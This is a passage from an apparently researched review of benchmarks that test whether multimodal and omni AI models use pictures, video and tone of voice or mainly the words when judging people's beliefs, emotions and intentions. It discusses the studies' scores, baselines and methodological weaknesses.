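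A written summary doesn't prove that the model used what it describes, either. In an example on Hugging Face's *HumanOmniV2* page, a man talks in a car. The model's output describes his furrowed brows and low, gentle voice, then says that he is helpless and angry. But it also quotes the subtitles, in which he complains that he can't stand his mother's pitiful attempts to please him. The words alone might have led to the same answer. Hiding the subtitles or changing the man's voice would show whether the descriptions made any difference.

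### Training omni models with text alone

In October, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* and trained omni models to reason without showing them any video or sound. The training questions were about written scripts that describe visuals, speech and other sounds. To answer them, the model has to keep track of people and events and combine facts from different parts of the script.

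This raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average over nine reasoning scores from 39.8 to 49.4, slightly more than the 47.4 it reached after training on real video and sound. The text method also used less than half the computing time. Even scripts invented entirely by a language model raised the average to 47.5. On Daily-Omni and WorldSense, the text-trained model scored 65.8 and 48.6, almost the same as the model de Vries and colleagues fine-tuned on real clips without written reasoning. Reasoning can therefore help omni models, though the method used for HumanOmniV2 seems to have taught it poorly.

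Cheng and colleagues think the models' main weakness is combining facts. They asked nine omni models simple questions about single facts in a clip, then kept the facts that every model got right. When a question required two of those facts, one from the sound and one from the picture, average accuracy was only 64.1%. Practice with written scripts could plausibly help models combine facts.

After the text training, all seven of the model's scores for visual and auditory perception fell, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and their average dropped from 77.4 to 76.4. A short period of training on real video and sound then raised the perception average to 78.5 and left the reasoning average at 48.5. The social results on *SocialOmni* fit this pattern. Text training raised the score for what to say in a conversation by 23.3 points, but it raised the score for identifying the speaker, which depends more on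 matching a voice to a face, by only 5.2. There are no question-only scores for the trained models, so some of the improvement could also come from better use of the questions' wording.

The choice of training questions may matter more than whether the model writes out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of the questions in Video-R1-260K, a popular training set, without the picture or video. A model can be rewarded for answering such questions correctly without using the picture or video. They therefore trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason using only the remaining questions, and another using the full set. On test questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer without the video, the original model scored 46.3% with 64 frames. Training on the full set lowered this to 42.9%, while training on the filtered set raised it to 47.9%.

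This is better evidence that training can make a model use visual information, but the effect was small. The model trained on the filtered questions beat the original by only 1.6 points, so filtering mostly prevented the harm done by training on the full set. The filtered questions were also harder in general, which may explain part of the benefit. The model received no sound, and the test questions were about general and academic videos, so the experiment does not show whether the same filtering would help a model interpret faces or voices.

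## What happens when the words alone are not enough?

A model can answer many questions in MoMentS and IntentBench from the transcript or the wording alone. Other researchers have tried to write questions that require the picture or the sound. Such a test succeeds if people do much worse without that input. A low model score doesn't show that the questions require it, because a model can also reason badly about evidence it has received.

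### Searching a simulated kitchen

The first tests of this kind used computer-generated households. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 600 questions based on 134 videos of a simulated person looking for everyday objects. Each question comes with a video clip and a text describing the rooms and the person's actions. The model chooses the more likely of two statements, so guessing scores 50%.

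In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table without picking it up, then heads towards some cabinets and a microwave. According to the text, the microwave contains a cupcake, which she has not yet found. Together, the video and text indicate that she is more likely to want the cupcake than the wine glass.

| | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |
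| GPT-4V (GPT-4 for text only) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 76.7 | 70.5 | 61.2 |

People lost 10.5 points without the video, so the test requires some visual evidence. However, the video and the text overlap a good deal. With 50% as the question-only score, the interaction for people is 93.0 − 68.9 − 82.5 + 50, or −8.4. It is positive for only two of the seven question types, both of which ask what the person in the video is looking for. In one, the answer depends on both the path that person is walking and the contents of containers further along it. People answered only 120 of the questions, about 17 per type, so the results for single types are rough.

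GPT-4V's overall score was close to chance, but its errors were systematic. In one type of question, a person looking for a cupcake is about to open a cabinet that contains none, so she presumably thinks there is one inside. GPT-4V chose that answer only 13% of the time, apparently because it treated the text's description of the cabinet's contents as her belief. In another type, a person opens a container and closes it without taking anything, so they probably want something else. GPT-4V was right 4% of the time, and Jin and colleagues suspect that it limited the possible goals to the objects inside.

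With the video alone, GPT-4V scored 34% and 48% on the two types, better than it did with both video and text. The text-only GPT-4 scored 12% and 3%, and GPT-4V made much the same errors when it had both inputs. This looks like text dominance, even though the text was accurate and useful to people.

### Dividing the evidence between video and text

Several of the same researchers then built a test with less overlap, *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025). It asks 900 three-option questions about 225 simulated interactions between two people. In some scenes, the text contains a conversation and the video shows what happens around it. In others, nobody speaks, and the text describes half of the events while the video shows the other half.

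One question is about Kevin, who is looking for a magazine. Jessica tells him to try the cabinet in the bedroom. He opens it and finds no magazine. Assuming Jessica knew what was in the cabinet, was she trying to help him, trying to hinder him, or indifferent to his goal?

The conversation reveals what Kevin wanted and where Jessica sent him, but not whether she told the truth. In the silent video, he opens a cabinet with no magazine in it, and a viewer can't tell why he went there. Together, the conversation and video show that she knowingly sent him to the wrong place, so she was probably hindering him. This evidence is mostly synergistic, the term in information theory for information that is available only when sources are combined.

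Other questions can be answered from the conversation and the question itself, without the video. In another scene, John asks where the beer is, Mary says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. The question is where Mary was least likely to think the beer was, assuming that she was trying to hinder him. To hinder him, she would name a place where she thought there was no beer, so the answer is the coffee table. A model could even get this right just by choosing the place mentioned in the conversation.

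Shortcuts like this may explain why models did best on questions about beliefs.

| | All questions | Beliefs about objects | Help or hinder | Beliefs about the other's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
| LIMP | 76.6 | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 52.8 | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 |

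LLaVA nearly matched people on beliefs about objects, but scored close to the 33% expected from guessing on the other two types of question. There are no scores for people or models given only the video or only the text, so it is uncertain how many questions need both.

LIMP, the researchers' own system, uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to extract actions from the video and GPT-4o to combine them with the text. It does not ask GPT-4o for the answer. Instead, it considers each possible state of mind and has GPT-4o estimate how likely the person's actions and words would be if it were true:

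P(state of mind | behaviour) ∝ P(state of mind) × the product of P(each action or remark | what came before, state of mind)

Suppose someone who knows the cabinet has no magazine would send Kevin there with probability 0.05 if trying to help him, 0.60 if trying to hinder him and 0.15 if indifferent. If the three motives were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Jessica was hindering him is 0.60/(0.05 + 0.60 + 0.15), or 75%. BIP-ALM, the system in the earlier test, works on the same principle.

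Both simulations test whether a model can follow where people go and what they find. The characters have no telling expressions or tones of voice, so a model that solved every item might still fail to recognize when someone says "great" sarcastically.

### Removing speech altogether

Mime lacks the dialogue that models usually rely on. *MIMEQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 806 questions about 101 mime videos from YouTube. Some questions are about what a performer is pretending to hold, and others are about motives, feelings or relationships. Models write their own answers, which GPT-4o graded, agreeing with a human grader 92% of the time.

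| Model | With video | Question only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3 | 15.5 | +22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 18.1 | +13.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.6 | 13.3 | +17.3 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 22.2 | 19.5 | +2.7 |
| InternVL2.5 | 21.6 | 20.6 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.1 | 13.2 | +6.9 |
| LLaVA-Video | 19.4 | 17.2 | +2.2 |

People scored 86.0% on this test. No model got more than about a fifth of the answers right without the video, so the test clearly requires the picture. The commercial models improved substantially with the video, while three of the four open models gained less than three points.

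The largest gap between people and Gemini 2.5 Pro was in recognising imaginary objects and activities, such as playing an invisible violin. People scored 89.8% on these questions and Gemini scored 28.4%. On questions about feelings, people scored 83.9% and Gemini scored 43.7%. Li and colleagues also sorted Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on 20 of the videos. About 40% came from misidentifying an imaginary object, 24% from misreading subtle behaviour, and 16% from following the wording of the question. In one sketch, surgeons talk on their phones during an operation and leave a phone inside the patient. When asked how the surgeons' actions aligned with their professionalism, Gemini praised them for performing surgery and mourning the patient.

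Models also did better on videos that contained meaningful writing, such as a sign announcing the topic. GPT-4o scored 37.9% on these and 24.5% on the rest. Videos with writing may be easier to understand for other reasons, but a second experiment avoided this problem by comparing the same videos with and without their titles. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL the titles, its score rose from 20.1% to 24.3%. This shows that language helps the model, but not that the model misuses it, because a title is legitimate evidence that would probably help people too.

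Training on mime videos gave mixed results on other tests of social understanding. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 2.6 points (±1.6) on IntentQA, a test about people's intentions in videos, compared with 3.7 points from training on IntentQA itself. On Social-IQ 2.0, mime training raised the score by 1.2 points, but that result varied by 3.0 points either way between runs. Li and colleagues describe both results as good generalization, but the Social-IQ gain is too uncertain to show this. Everyday conversation also requires different skills from mime, since people seldom act out invisible objects and usually speak while they gesture.

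### Gestures that mean nothing

*Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on everyday body language, using four-second clips from sitcoms, films and reality shows. Its benchmark, Motion2Mind, covers 222 kinds of nonverbal cue, such as touching one's neck or leaning forward. Annotators chose the meaning of each cue from a published dictionary of body language, or marked it as having no particular meaning in that scene. In one task, the model identifies which cue appears in the clip. In another, it is told the cue and says what it means, with up to a minute of dialogue as context. In a third, it gives the next line of dialogue.

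| Task | Psychologists | Other people | OpenAI's o1 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a meaningful cue | 76.3 | 63.3 | 64.9 | 65.5 |
| Recognise that a cue is meaningless | 86.3 | 73.3 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Choose the next line | 90.0 | 83.3 | 95.7 | 83.2 |

On meaningful cues, the two models did about as well as people without training in psychology. Their main weakness was reading too much into ordinary movements. In one clip, o1 interpreted a person's sitting forward as an attempt to show empathy, although the annotators had judged the movement meaningless. The smallest Qwen model never recognised that a cue was meaningless. A user who asked such a model about a colleague's posture might get a confident explanation even if the posture meant nothing.

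The explanation task gives the model the name of the cue, so a correct answer does not show that the model saw it. A model may be able to choose the next line from the dialogue alone, which could be why o1 outscored the psychologists on the next-line task. Non-experts did not outperform all the models on that task or at explaining meaningful cues, although Lee and colleagues conclude that even non-experts outperform all the models on key tasks.

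Tests of detection would be better evidence about perception, but one version was badly balanced. InternVL3-2B, a small model, scored 95.6% when asked whether a given cue appeared. Lee and colleagues suspect that it simply tended to answer "appears", which could produce such a high score only if that answer was nearly always correct. This imbalance also makes o1's 45.0% hard to interpret, since it may reflect reluctance to answer "appears" as much as poor perception. When the models chose among four cues, they scored 59% to 68%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but there is no human score for comparison.

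### Films with the script attached

*MovieGraph-ToM*, a 2026 benchmark by Wei, Ni and colleagues, contains about 65,000 questions drawn from 30 feature films. The models did not watch the films. For each question, they received the relevant part of the script and at most five still frames.

A script describes action as well as giving the dialogue, so it may already put the useful visual evidence into words. It often seems to do so, since the text-only DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 87.8%, ahead of GPT-4o mini (85.1%) and the multimodal Qwen2.5-VL-72B (85.9%). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 92.0%, but it was also used to propose the facts and relationships from which the questions were made, which may have given it an advantage.

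The answer format also made some questions harder. When more than one option could be correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 70.8% and GPT-4o mini's from 93.8% to 35.4%. Selecting exactly the right set of statements is harder than picking the best one, with or without pictures. The main results include no comparison with the frames removed, so the scores don't show how well models read faces.

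### One picture of a meeting

Tang and colleagues did make that comparison, for both models and people. Their benchmark, GroupToM-Bench, published in June 2026, has 240 scenes, each with a written dialogue and one generated picture of the group. In one example, a committee approves a plan that its members privately doubt. Each scene has 13 questions about individual beliefs, desires and intentions, tension in the group, the effect of hierarchy, and what the group will do and why. Most are multiple-choice questions with one or more correct options, and the model gets credit only if it selects exactly the right set. GPT-5 grades the written answers.

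Five researchers with postgraduate degrees in psychology or related fields provided the human scores. The table shows averages over the seven levels of the test.

| | Dialogue and picture | Dialogue only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.6 | 85.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.0 | 54.5 | 0.5 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models have "severe visual blindness". Removing the picture lowered people's scores more than the models' scores, which the researchers take as proof that people use expressions and positions in the room to resolve ambiguities in the dialogue. But when discussing the test's limitations, they also take GPT-4o's small drop as a sign that the benchmark does not always require the picture, and they acknowledge that some items can be partly solved from the text.

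The human results support the second reading. People still scored 85.6 without the picture, so it made a difference on only about one question in 25. A model that used pictures as well as people do would also lose about four points. A model that understood the dialogue poorly might depend on the picture more than people do and lose more. Still, the evidence for blindness is a difference of only 2.1 points between people and GPT-4o, and 3.5 between people and Qwen3-VL-8B.

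The picture also explains little of the models' overall weakness. GPT-4o was 28.6 points behind people with the picture and 26.5 points behind when both had only the dialogue, so nearly all of the gap comes from how the model interprets the conversation. GPT-4o often predicted that groups would reach a sensible agreement. This kind of optimism accounted for 48% of its errors about what a group would do, and 61% of Qwen3-VL-8B's.

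One published scene shows why the picture matters so little. Four doctors discuss a brain scan. The senior neurologist, Dr. Hale, says early on that it looks like a tumour, and a junior doctor, Dr. Rivera, expresses doubt but ends by saying "Understood." One question asks which visual and conversational signs suggest that the agreement is fragile. Slightly shortened, the options are:

- One senior clinician is pointing at the scan and controlling the group's visual focus.
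- The younger participant remains at the edge of the group and does not take over the explanation.
- Every participant repeats the same conclusion with the same confidence.
- The more cautious participant ends with brief compliance, not a clear change of mind based on evidence.

All the options except the third are correct. A model without the picture can use the dialogue to reject the third option and confirm the fourth. The first two options describe in words the visual signs that the question mentions, and both fit what the dialogue shows about the doctors' seniority.

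The strict scoring can also penalise a reasonable reader. On another question, about what Dr. Rivera believes, the answer key accepts the statement that the strongest label may be arriving faster than the scan can support. It rejects the statement that treating "tumour" as the leading direction is understandable, but that people in the room may be settling on the label faster than the scan warrants. A reader who selects both receives no credit.

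The size of the losses is also uncertain. GPT-4o's losses on the five multiple-choice levels all fall between 1.8 and 2.0 points. With 480 questions per level, chance alone would normally spread the results more widely. Another team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on differences this small. It would be more informative to use only the questions that people get wrong without the picture, and Tang and colleagues propose something close to this for future work.

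### Game clips without sound

Researchers can use video games to check answers about characters' motives against the game's own records. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) contains 532 questions about clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a game in which players' choices lead to different versions of the story. Each question has six options, and the correct answer comes from the game's script, its map of possible storylines, or its scores for how much one character likes another. For example, if a question asks what would have happened if a character had lied, the researchers can look up the branch in which the character lies.

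Huang and colleagues tested eight models and report that audio was important for questions about emotions and causes. The questions come with a short written background but no transcript, so the audio may have helped by supplying the characters' words rather than their tone.

A model could also answer some questions about relationships by reading text on the screen, unless the researchers masked it before testing. The game displays a message when one character's opinion of another changes, and the researchers cut the clips to preserve these messages. Questions about moral dilemmas have a different limitation, since the correct answer is whatever most players chose, which is a fact about players' decisions in a game rather than a character's state of mind.

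### Pictures made from the text

A picture can supply missing evidence only if it contains something the text does not. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, using written household scenes in which a person performs several actions and then gives a robot a vague instruction, such as "Could you pass that?" The robot has to infer which object the person wants.

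FISER, an existing method, prompts a language model to infer the person's goal and then work out what the robot should do. CEMIR, the new method, adds a description and a picture of every action, both generated from the text of the scene. The researchers compared the methods on 400 scenes with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, at four levels of difficulty. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Removing the descriptions or the pictures from CEMIR made no significant difference either.

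Poor pictures are unlikely to be the main reason, since two annotators checked 498 of the generated steps and found that 94% matched the scene. But the pictures could not have contained independent evidence about the person's goal, because an image generator adds general knowledge of kitchens and people, not observations of this particular kitchen. By the information measures described earlier, such a picture has almost no unique information. It could help only by making facts in the text easier to use.

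Each comparison involved only 100 scenes, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points and does not prove that the two methods are equally good. It also provides little evidence about whether models can use real video. In principle, the pictures in GroupToM-Bench could be more useful, because its designers specified each character's private intentions before generating the scenes. A character's face might show reluctance that the dialogue conceals.

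### Failure to perceive, failure to combine, or an undemanding test?

When a model fails a question that requires the picture, researchers can describe the picture to it in words and ask again. If it answers correctly, the problem was probably perception. If it still fails, it is having trouble drawing a conclusion from facts it already has.

Li and colleagues tried this with a mime who lifts two imaginary children and juggles them. When asked what happened after the man raised his hands, Gemini 1.5 Pro said he was swinging on a trapeze. The model correctly answered that he juggled the children when the question mentioned that he had lifted two of them. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the large share of errors that came from misidentified objects.

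Shi and colleagues got a different result from the same kind of check in MuMA-ToM. GPT-4o scored 53.2% when given a correct account of the characters' actions and 50.6% when working from video frames, so better perception would have helped it very little. Yet LIMP scored 76.6% by using GPT-4o to estimate how likely each action was under each motive. GPT-4o evidently contained much of the knowledge the task required but did not use it when asked for the answer directly.

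Perception mattered more in some cases. In one scene, Mary sends Michael to a microwave that contains no carrot. Gemini 1.5 Pro could not identify the carrot in the video and concluded that Mary was helping. In a similar scene about beer, the model treated any answer to a question as help, even a misleading one.

| Test | Does it need the picture or sound? | What the models' failures mainly show |
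|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | Partly | Failure to combine facts about beliefs and goals |
| MuMA-ToM | Probably, for many questions | Failure to combine, with some failures to perceive |
| MimeQA | Yes | Failure to perceive |
| Motion2Mind | Uncertain, and doubtful for the next line | Overinterpretation of cues |
| MovieGraph-ToM | Rarely, judging by a text-only model | Little about sight |
| GroupToM-Bench | Rarely | Poor understanding of the dialogue |
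| SocialReasonBench | Sound, but perhaps only for the words | Unclear without a transcript condition |
| CEMIR and FISER | No, by design | Nothing about perception |

Neither GPT-4o's errors on MuMA-ToM nor GPT-4V's on MMToM-QA clearly show a failure to combine sight with words. GPT-4o did badly even when it had the actions in writing, so it would probably have struggled with the same story as text alone. GPT-4V's errors come closer, since adding text made it worse on two types of question. But it had scored no better than guessing on both types with video alone, so the text did not override a correct reading of the scene. A test for this failure would need questions that a model can answer when all the facts are in writing, but not when it must take one fact from the words and another from the picture, even though it can report both facts correctly.

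## Do models hear the tone of voice or only the words?

Researchers can isolate tone of voice more easily than facial expression, because an actor or a speech synthesiser can say the same sentence in two different tones. If a model's answer changes with the tone while the words stay the same, the model must have used the sound. Since late 2025, several teams have run such tests on audio language models, which take sound as well as text. The tests also work on omni models if they get no video. Most teams conclude that the models follow the words. Their evidence is good when the words and voice express different emotions, but some of the same tests show that models can detect tone when the words express no emotion.

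### Four kinds of speech

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, introduced LISTEN, a set of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the emotion in short recordings. It has four conditions:

- **Neutral words:** actors say sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones.
- **Matching words and tone:** both express the same emotion.
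- **Conflicting words and tone:** the clips are sarcastic lines from television, where the wording suggests one emotion and the delivery another.
- **No words:** people laugh, sigh or make other sounds.

In the first three conditions, the models received only the transcript, only the sound, or both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for every condition that included the sound.

| | Neutral, sound | Neutral, with transcript | Matching, sound | Matching, with transcript | Conflicting, sound | Conflicting, with transcript | No words |
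|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 39.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 25.3 | 42.4 | 43.1 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 21.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
| Always the commonest emotion | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 32.6 |
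| Random guessing | 12.5 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

When the words are neutral, a model that only transcribed the speech would label almost every clip "neutral". No single emotion is correct for more than 16.9% of those clips, so such a model could score at most about 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored about twice that from sound alone, so they must have used information in the actors' voices. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that current models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen" is therefore too strong for these two models, though it fits Baichuan-Omni-1.5 better.

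Adding the transcript raised Gemini's score to 41.7% but lowered Qwen's to 19.8%, little better than always naming the most common emotion. The recording already contained the words, so the transcript gave Qwen no new evidence. Seeing neutral words in writing apparently made it more likely to ignore the voice. But the prompts may explain some of the drop, because the sound-only prompt focused on the voice, while the prompt for both inputs focused on the voice and the words.

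The scores for conflicting words and tone are higher but less impressive, because always naming the most common emotion would score 39.0%. Seven of the ten model scores are below that, and two are above it by only 0.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 42.6%, but the condition has only 381 questions, so the standard error of any score is at least 2.5 points and this lead could be due to chance.

A model can fall short of this baseline and still use the sound, because nobody told it which emotion was commonest. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated a third baseline, based on how often each model gave each answer:

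expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is how often the model names emotion i, and qᵢ is how often emotion i is correct. The result is the score the model would get if it used each label just as often but assigned the labels to clips at random. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with both inputs, this is 23.3%, well below the actual 42.6%, so the model's answers did depend on the clip. But models given the audio labelled many of the sarcastic lines "ridicule" or "frustration", even where the correct answer was sadness or disgust. They may have detected the sarcasm without identifying the speaker's emotion.

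Every model scored lower on wordless sounds than a baseline that always guesses the most common emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, labeling most of the sounds neutral. Text dominance cannot explain this failure because there was no text.

### Contradicting the speaker in writing

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested what models do when a transcript contradicts the recording. The test, called ALME, has 57,602 recordings of real speech in eight languages, each paired with a transcript in which one detail is wrong. A speaker might say "three cats" while the transcript reads "five cats", and the model has to choose between three and five. Billa told the models that the transcript might be incorrect and that they should answer from the recording.

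Billa's measure is the text dominance ratio:

text dominance ratio = answers that follow the text ÷ (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the audio)

For two of the models, Billa also ran a control that replaced the recording with a speech recogniser's transcript. The model had to choose between two written versions and was given the same kind of warning about which one to trust.

| Model | Followed the text over the audio | Followed the wrong one of two texts | Correct from sound alone |
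|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 1.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| Ultravox v0.6 | 48.8% | not tested | 82.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 63.2% | not tested | 77.9% |

Gemini followed the audio in 83.4% of cases. The evidence for text dominance comes from comparison with the control, where both versions were in writing and Gemini almost always followed the instruction about which to trust. When the correct version was a recording, it failed to follow the instruction about ten times as often.

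Mishearing explains only part of the difference. Gemini got 2.8% of questions wrong when given only the audio, which could account for about 3 of the 16.6 points. Uncertainty about the audio might account for more. If a recording probably says "three" but isn't fully clear, there is some reason to follow a written "five", whereas two written versions are equally easy to read. Results also varied by language, with Gemini following the text in 8.1% of English conflicts and 31.8% of Chinese ones.

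Telling the model that the transcript was deliberately corrupted helped more than asking it to listen carefully. On the English and Japanese questions, Gemini followed the text 19.0% of the time under Billa's usual warning, 3.8% when told the transcript was corrupted, and 33.0% when it had to transcribe the recording before answering.

Billa changed numbers, adjectives, times of day and whether a sentence contained "not", so these results concern what the speaker said rather than the tone of voice. A perfect speech recogniser with no sense of tone could get every question right. In the office scene, ALME would test whether a model follows a transcript that gives the day of the presentation as Thursday when the man said Friday, but not whether the model detects the flatness of the woman's "great".

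### Do models hear the tone and disregard it?

*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did test tone. Its emotion clips came from the synthetic recordings in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025), on which models had also relied mainly on the words. Each sentence is spoken in an angry, a happy, a neutral and a sad voice. Models described the emotional tone of the voice in their own words, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the voice, the misleading text or neither.

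At the first level of difficulty, the voice conflicts with the words of the sentence. At the second, voice and words agree, but the written prompt misstates the emotion. The third combines a conflicting voice with a misleading prompt. The last column of the table gives Xiong and colleagues' score for whether a model responds to changes in the sound.

| Model | Conflicting words | Misleading prompt | Both | Sensitivity score, first level |
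|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 81.1 |
| SALMONN | 9.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1 | 22.2 | 3.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 15.9 | 0.1 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 94.0 |

Guessing at random among the four emotions would score 25%. Every model scored much lower than that at the first level, as we would expect if they were relying on the words. GPT-4o-Audio gave the answer the words suggested about 65% of the time, and most of its other answers were vague or matched neither cue.

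At the second level, the voice and the spoken words both point to the right emotion, so a model that ignored tone could still answer correctly from the words. Most answers were wrong anyway, because the models followed a false description in the prompt. GPT-4o-Audio repeated that description 94.8% of the time.

Xiong and colleagues conclude from the high sensitivity scores that models "hear the acoustic evidence but do not act on it", but a model that ignores the voice can also score high. The score counts how often the judge's verdict changes when a matching voice replaces a conflicting one. If a model calls a cheerful sentence "happy" regardless of the voice, the judge marks that answer correct when the voice is happy and misled when the voice is sad. The model then counts as sensitive, although its answer did not change. The two least accurate models also have the highest sensitivity scores,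 which is the pattern this flaw would produce.

Another part of the same benchmark, where the words suggest a speaker of the wrong age or sex, gives better evidence that models hear voices. SALMONN answered 72.8% of those questions from the voice, and Qwen3-Omni 71.1%. These models could evidently use the voice to judge a speaker's age or sex even when the words conflicted with it, but they seldom did so to judge emotion. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), which examines the networks' internals, reports that every model's audio encoder represented tone strongly. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) traces where later parts of a network suppress it.

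Emotion is also harder for people to judge than age or sex. Human listeners identified the speaker's age and sex correctly on every sampled clip, but chose the intended emotion only 51.7% of the time. On clips where at least three listeners agreed, they were right 69.4% of the time. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026), which also used synthetic voices, a majority of three listeners recognised the intended emotion in 64.6% of clips. A model should therefore not be expected to score near 100%, though people still did far better than any model on the DEAF clips.

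### Disagreement in ordinary recordings

LISTEN's sarcastic lines and DEAF's synthetic voices are extreme cases. Jing and Laban instead measured how far words and voice diverge in existing recordings, and whether models make more mistakes when the gap is larger.

They placed the words and the voice on the same three scales: how pleasant the emotion is, how aroused the speaker is, and how much in control the speaker is. They scored the words by averaging published ratings of each word, and the voice by using a program trained to estimate the three values from sound. They then calculated the distance between the two points. If the words of a remark scored 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 and the voice scored −0.1, −0.4 and 0, the distance would be √(0.9² + 0.6² + 0.3²), or about 1.1.

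The last step turns distance into a probability. Jing and Laban fitted two overlapping bell curves, one centred on small distances and one on large ones, to the distances in the training recordings. A recording's incongruence score is the probability that it belongs to the large-distance curve. As a check, two people judged 180 recordings, and their judgements correlated with the score at 0.65. The two people agreed with each other only moderately, so the score measures something that people find hard to judge.

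The team tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 on three collections: scripted emotional sentences (eNTERFACE), dialogue from the television series *Friends* (MELD) and online opinion videos (MOSEI). The table shows the factor by which the odds of an error change when the score rises by one standard deviation, after adjusting for the emotion and other features of the recording. Values above 1 mean that errors become more likely as the score rises.

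| Collection | Transcript only | Transcript and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted sentences | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| *Friends* | 1.11 (could be chance) | 1.15 |
| Opinion videos | 1.22 | 1.20 |

When given the audio, the model made more errors in all three collections if the words and voice disagreed. The effect is modest. An odds ratio of 1.25 would raise a 20% error rate to about 24%.

Jing and Laban argue that the model has trouble reconciling the two cues, because if it ignored the voice, disagreement between the cues would cause no more errors with sound than without it. The results on scripted sentences support this, but in the other two collections, adding sound did not significantly change the effect of disagreement. In the opinion videos, the disagreement score predicted errors just as well without audio, so it may partly identify remarks whose wording is hard to interpret.

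The comparison also depends on which model reads the transcript. Researchers often give the transcript to a text model and the sound to an audio model. Jing and Laban gave the same transcripts to gpt-5.2 and gpt-audio-1.5, which were about equally accurate. But on the scripted sentences, the odds ratio for the effect of disagreement on errors was 1.12 for gpt-5.2, which could be chance, and 0.78 for gpt-audio-1.5, which means significantly fewer errors. A team that compared gpt-5.2 on transcripts with gpt-audio-1.5 on sound would have concluded that the voice made little difference to this effect. Using gpt-audio-1.5 for both showed that it made a large difference. On the other two collections, the choice of model for the transcripts hardly mattered.

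The main result also did not hold in every check. The effect on *Friends* disappeared when the team used a different program to score the voice. The effect on opinion videos did not appear in the Qwen or GLM models, and it was no longer statistically significant when the team counted unusable answers as errors.

Adding sound did not always improve overall accuracy, either. With a prompt that explained how to resolve conflicts, sound raised gpt-audio-1.5's accuracy on the scripted sentences from 81.4% to 90.7% but lowered it on *Friends* from 60.6% to 54.0%.

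### How strong must the tone be?

In LISTEN, DEAF and the earlier test of incongruent speech, models rarely identify the emotion in the voice when the words express a different one. ALME, which does not test emotion, shows a similar preference for written words. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones make clearer use of sound.

In November, Peng, Nuchged and Yao tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 audio tasks (*Beyond the Transcript*, 2026). They measured what a recording adds to its words by comparing the original recording with a synthetic voice reading the same transcript, and separately by giving the model the transcript and then adding the recording.

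| Type of task | Gain over synthetic reading, Gemini | Gain over transcript, Gemini | Gain over synthetic reading, open models | Gain over transcript, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recording as a whole, such as speaker, emotion or scene | +27.7 | +23.8 | +9.8 | +8.0 |
| Patterns within it, such as stress or pitch | +26.4 | +22.6 | +3.1 | +2.7 |

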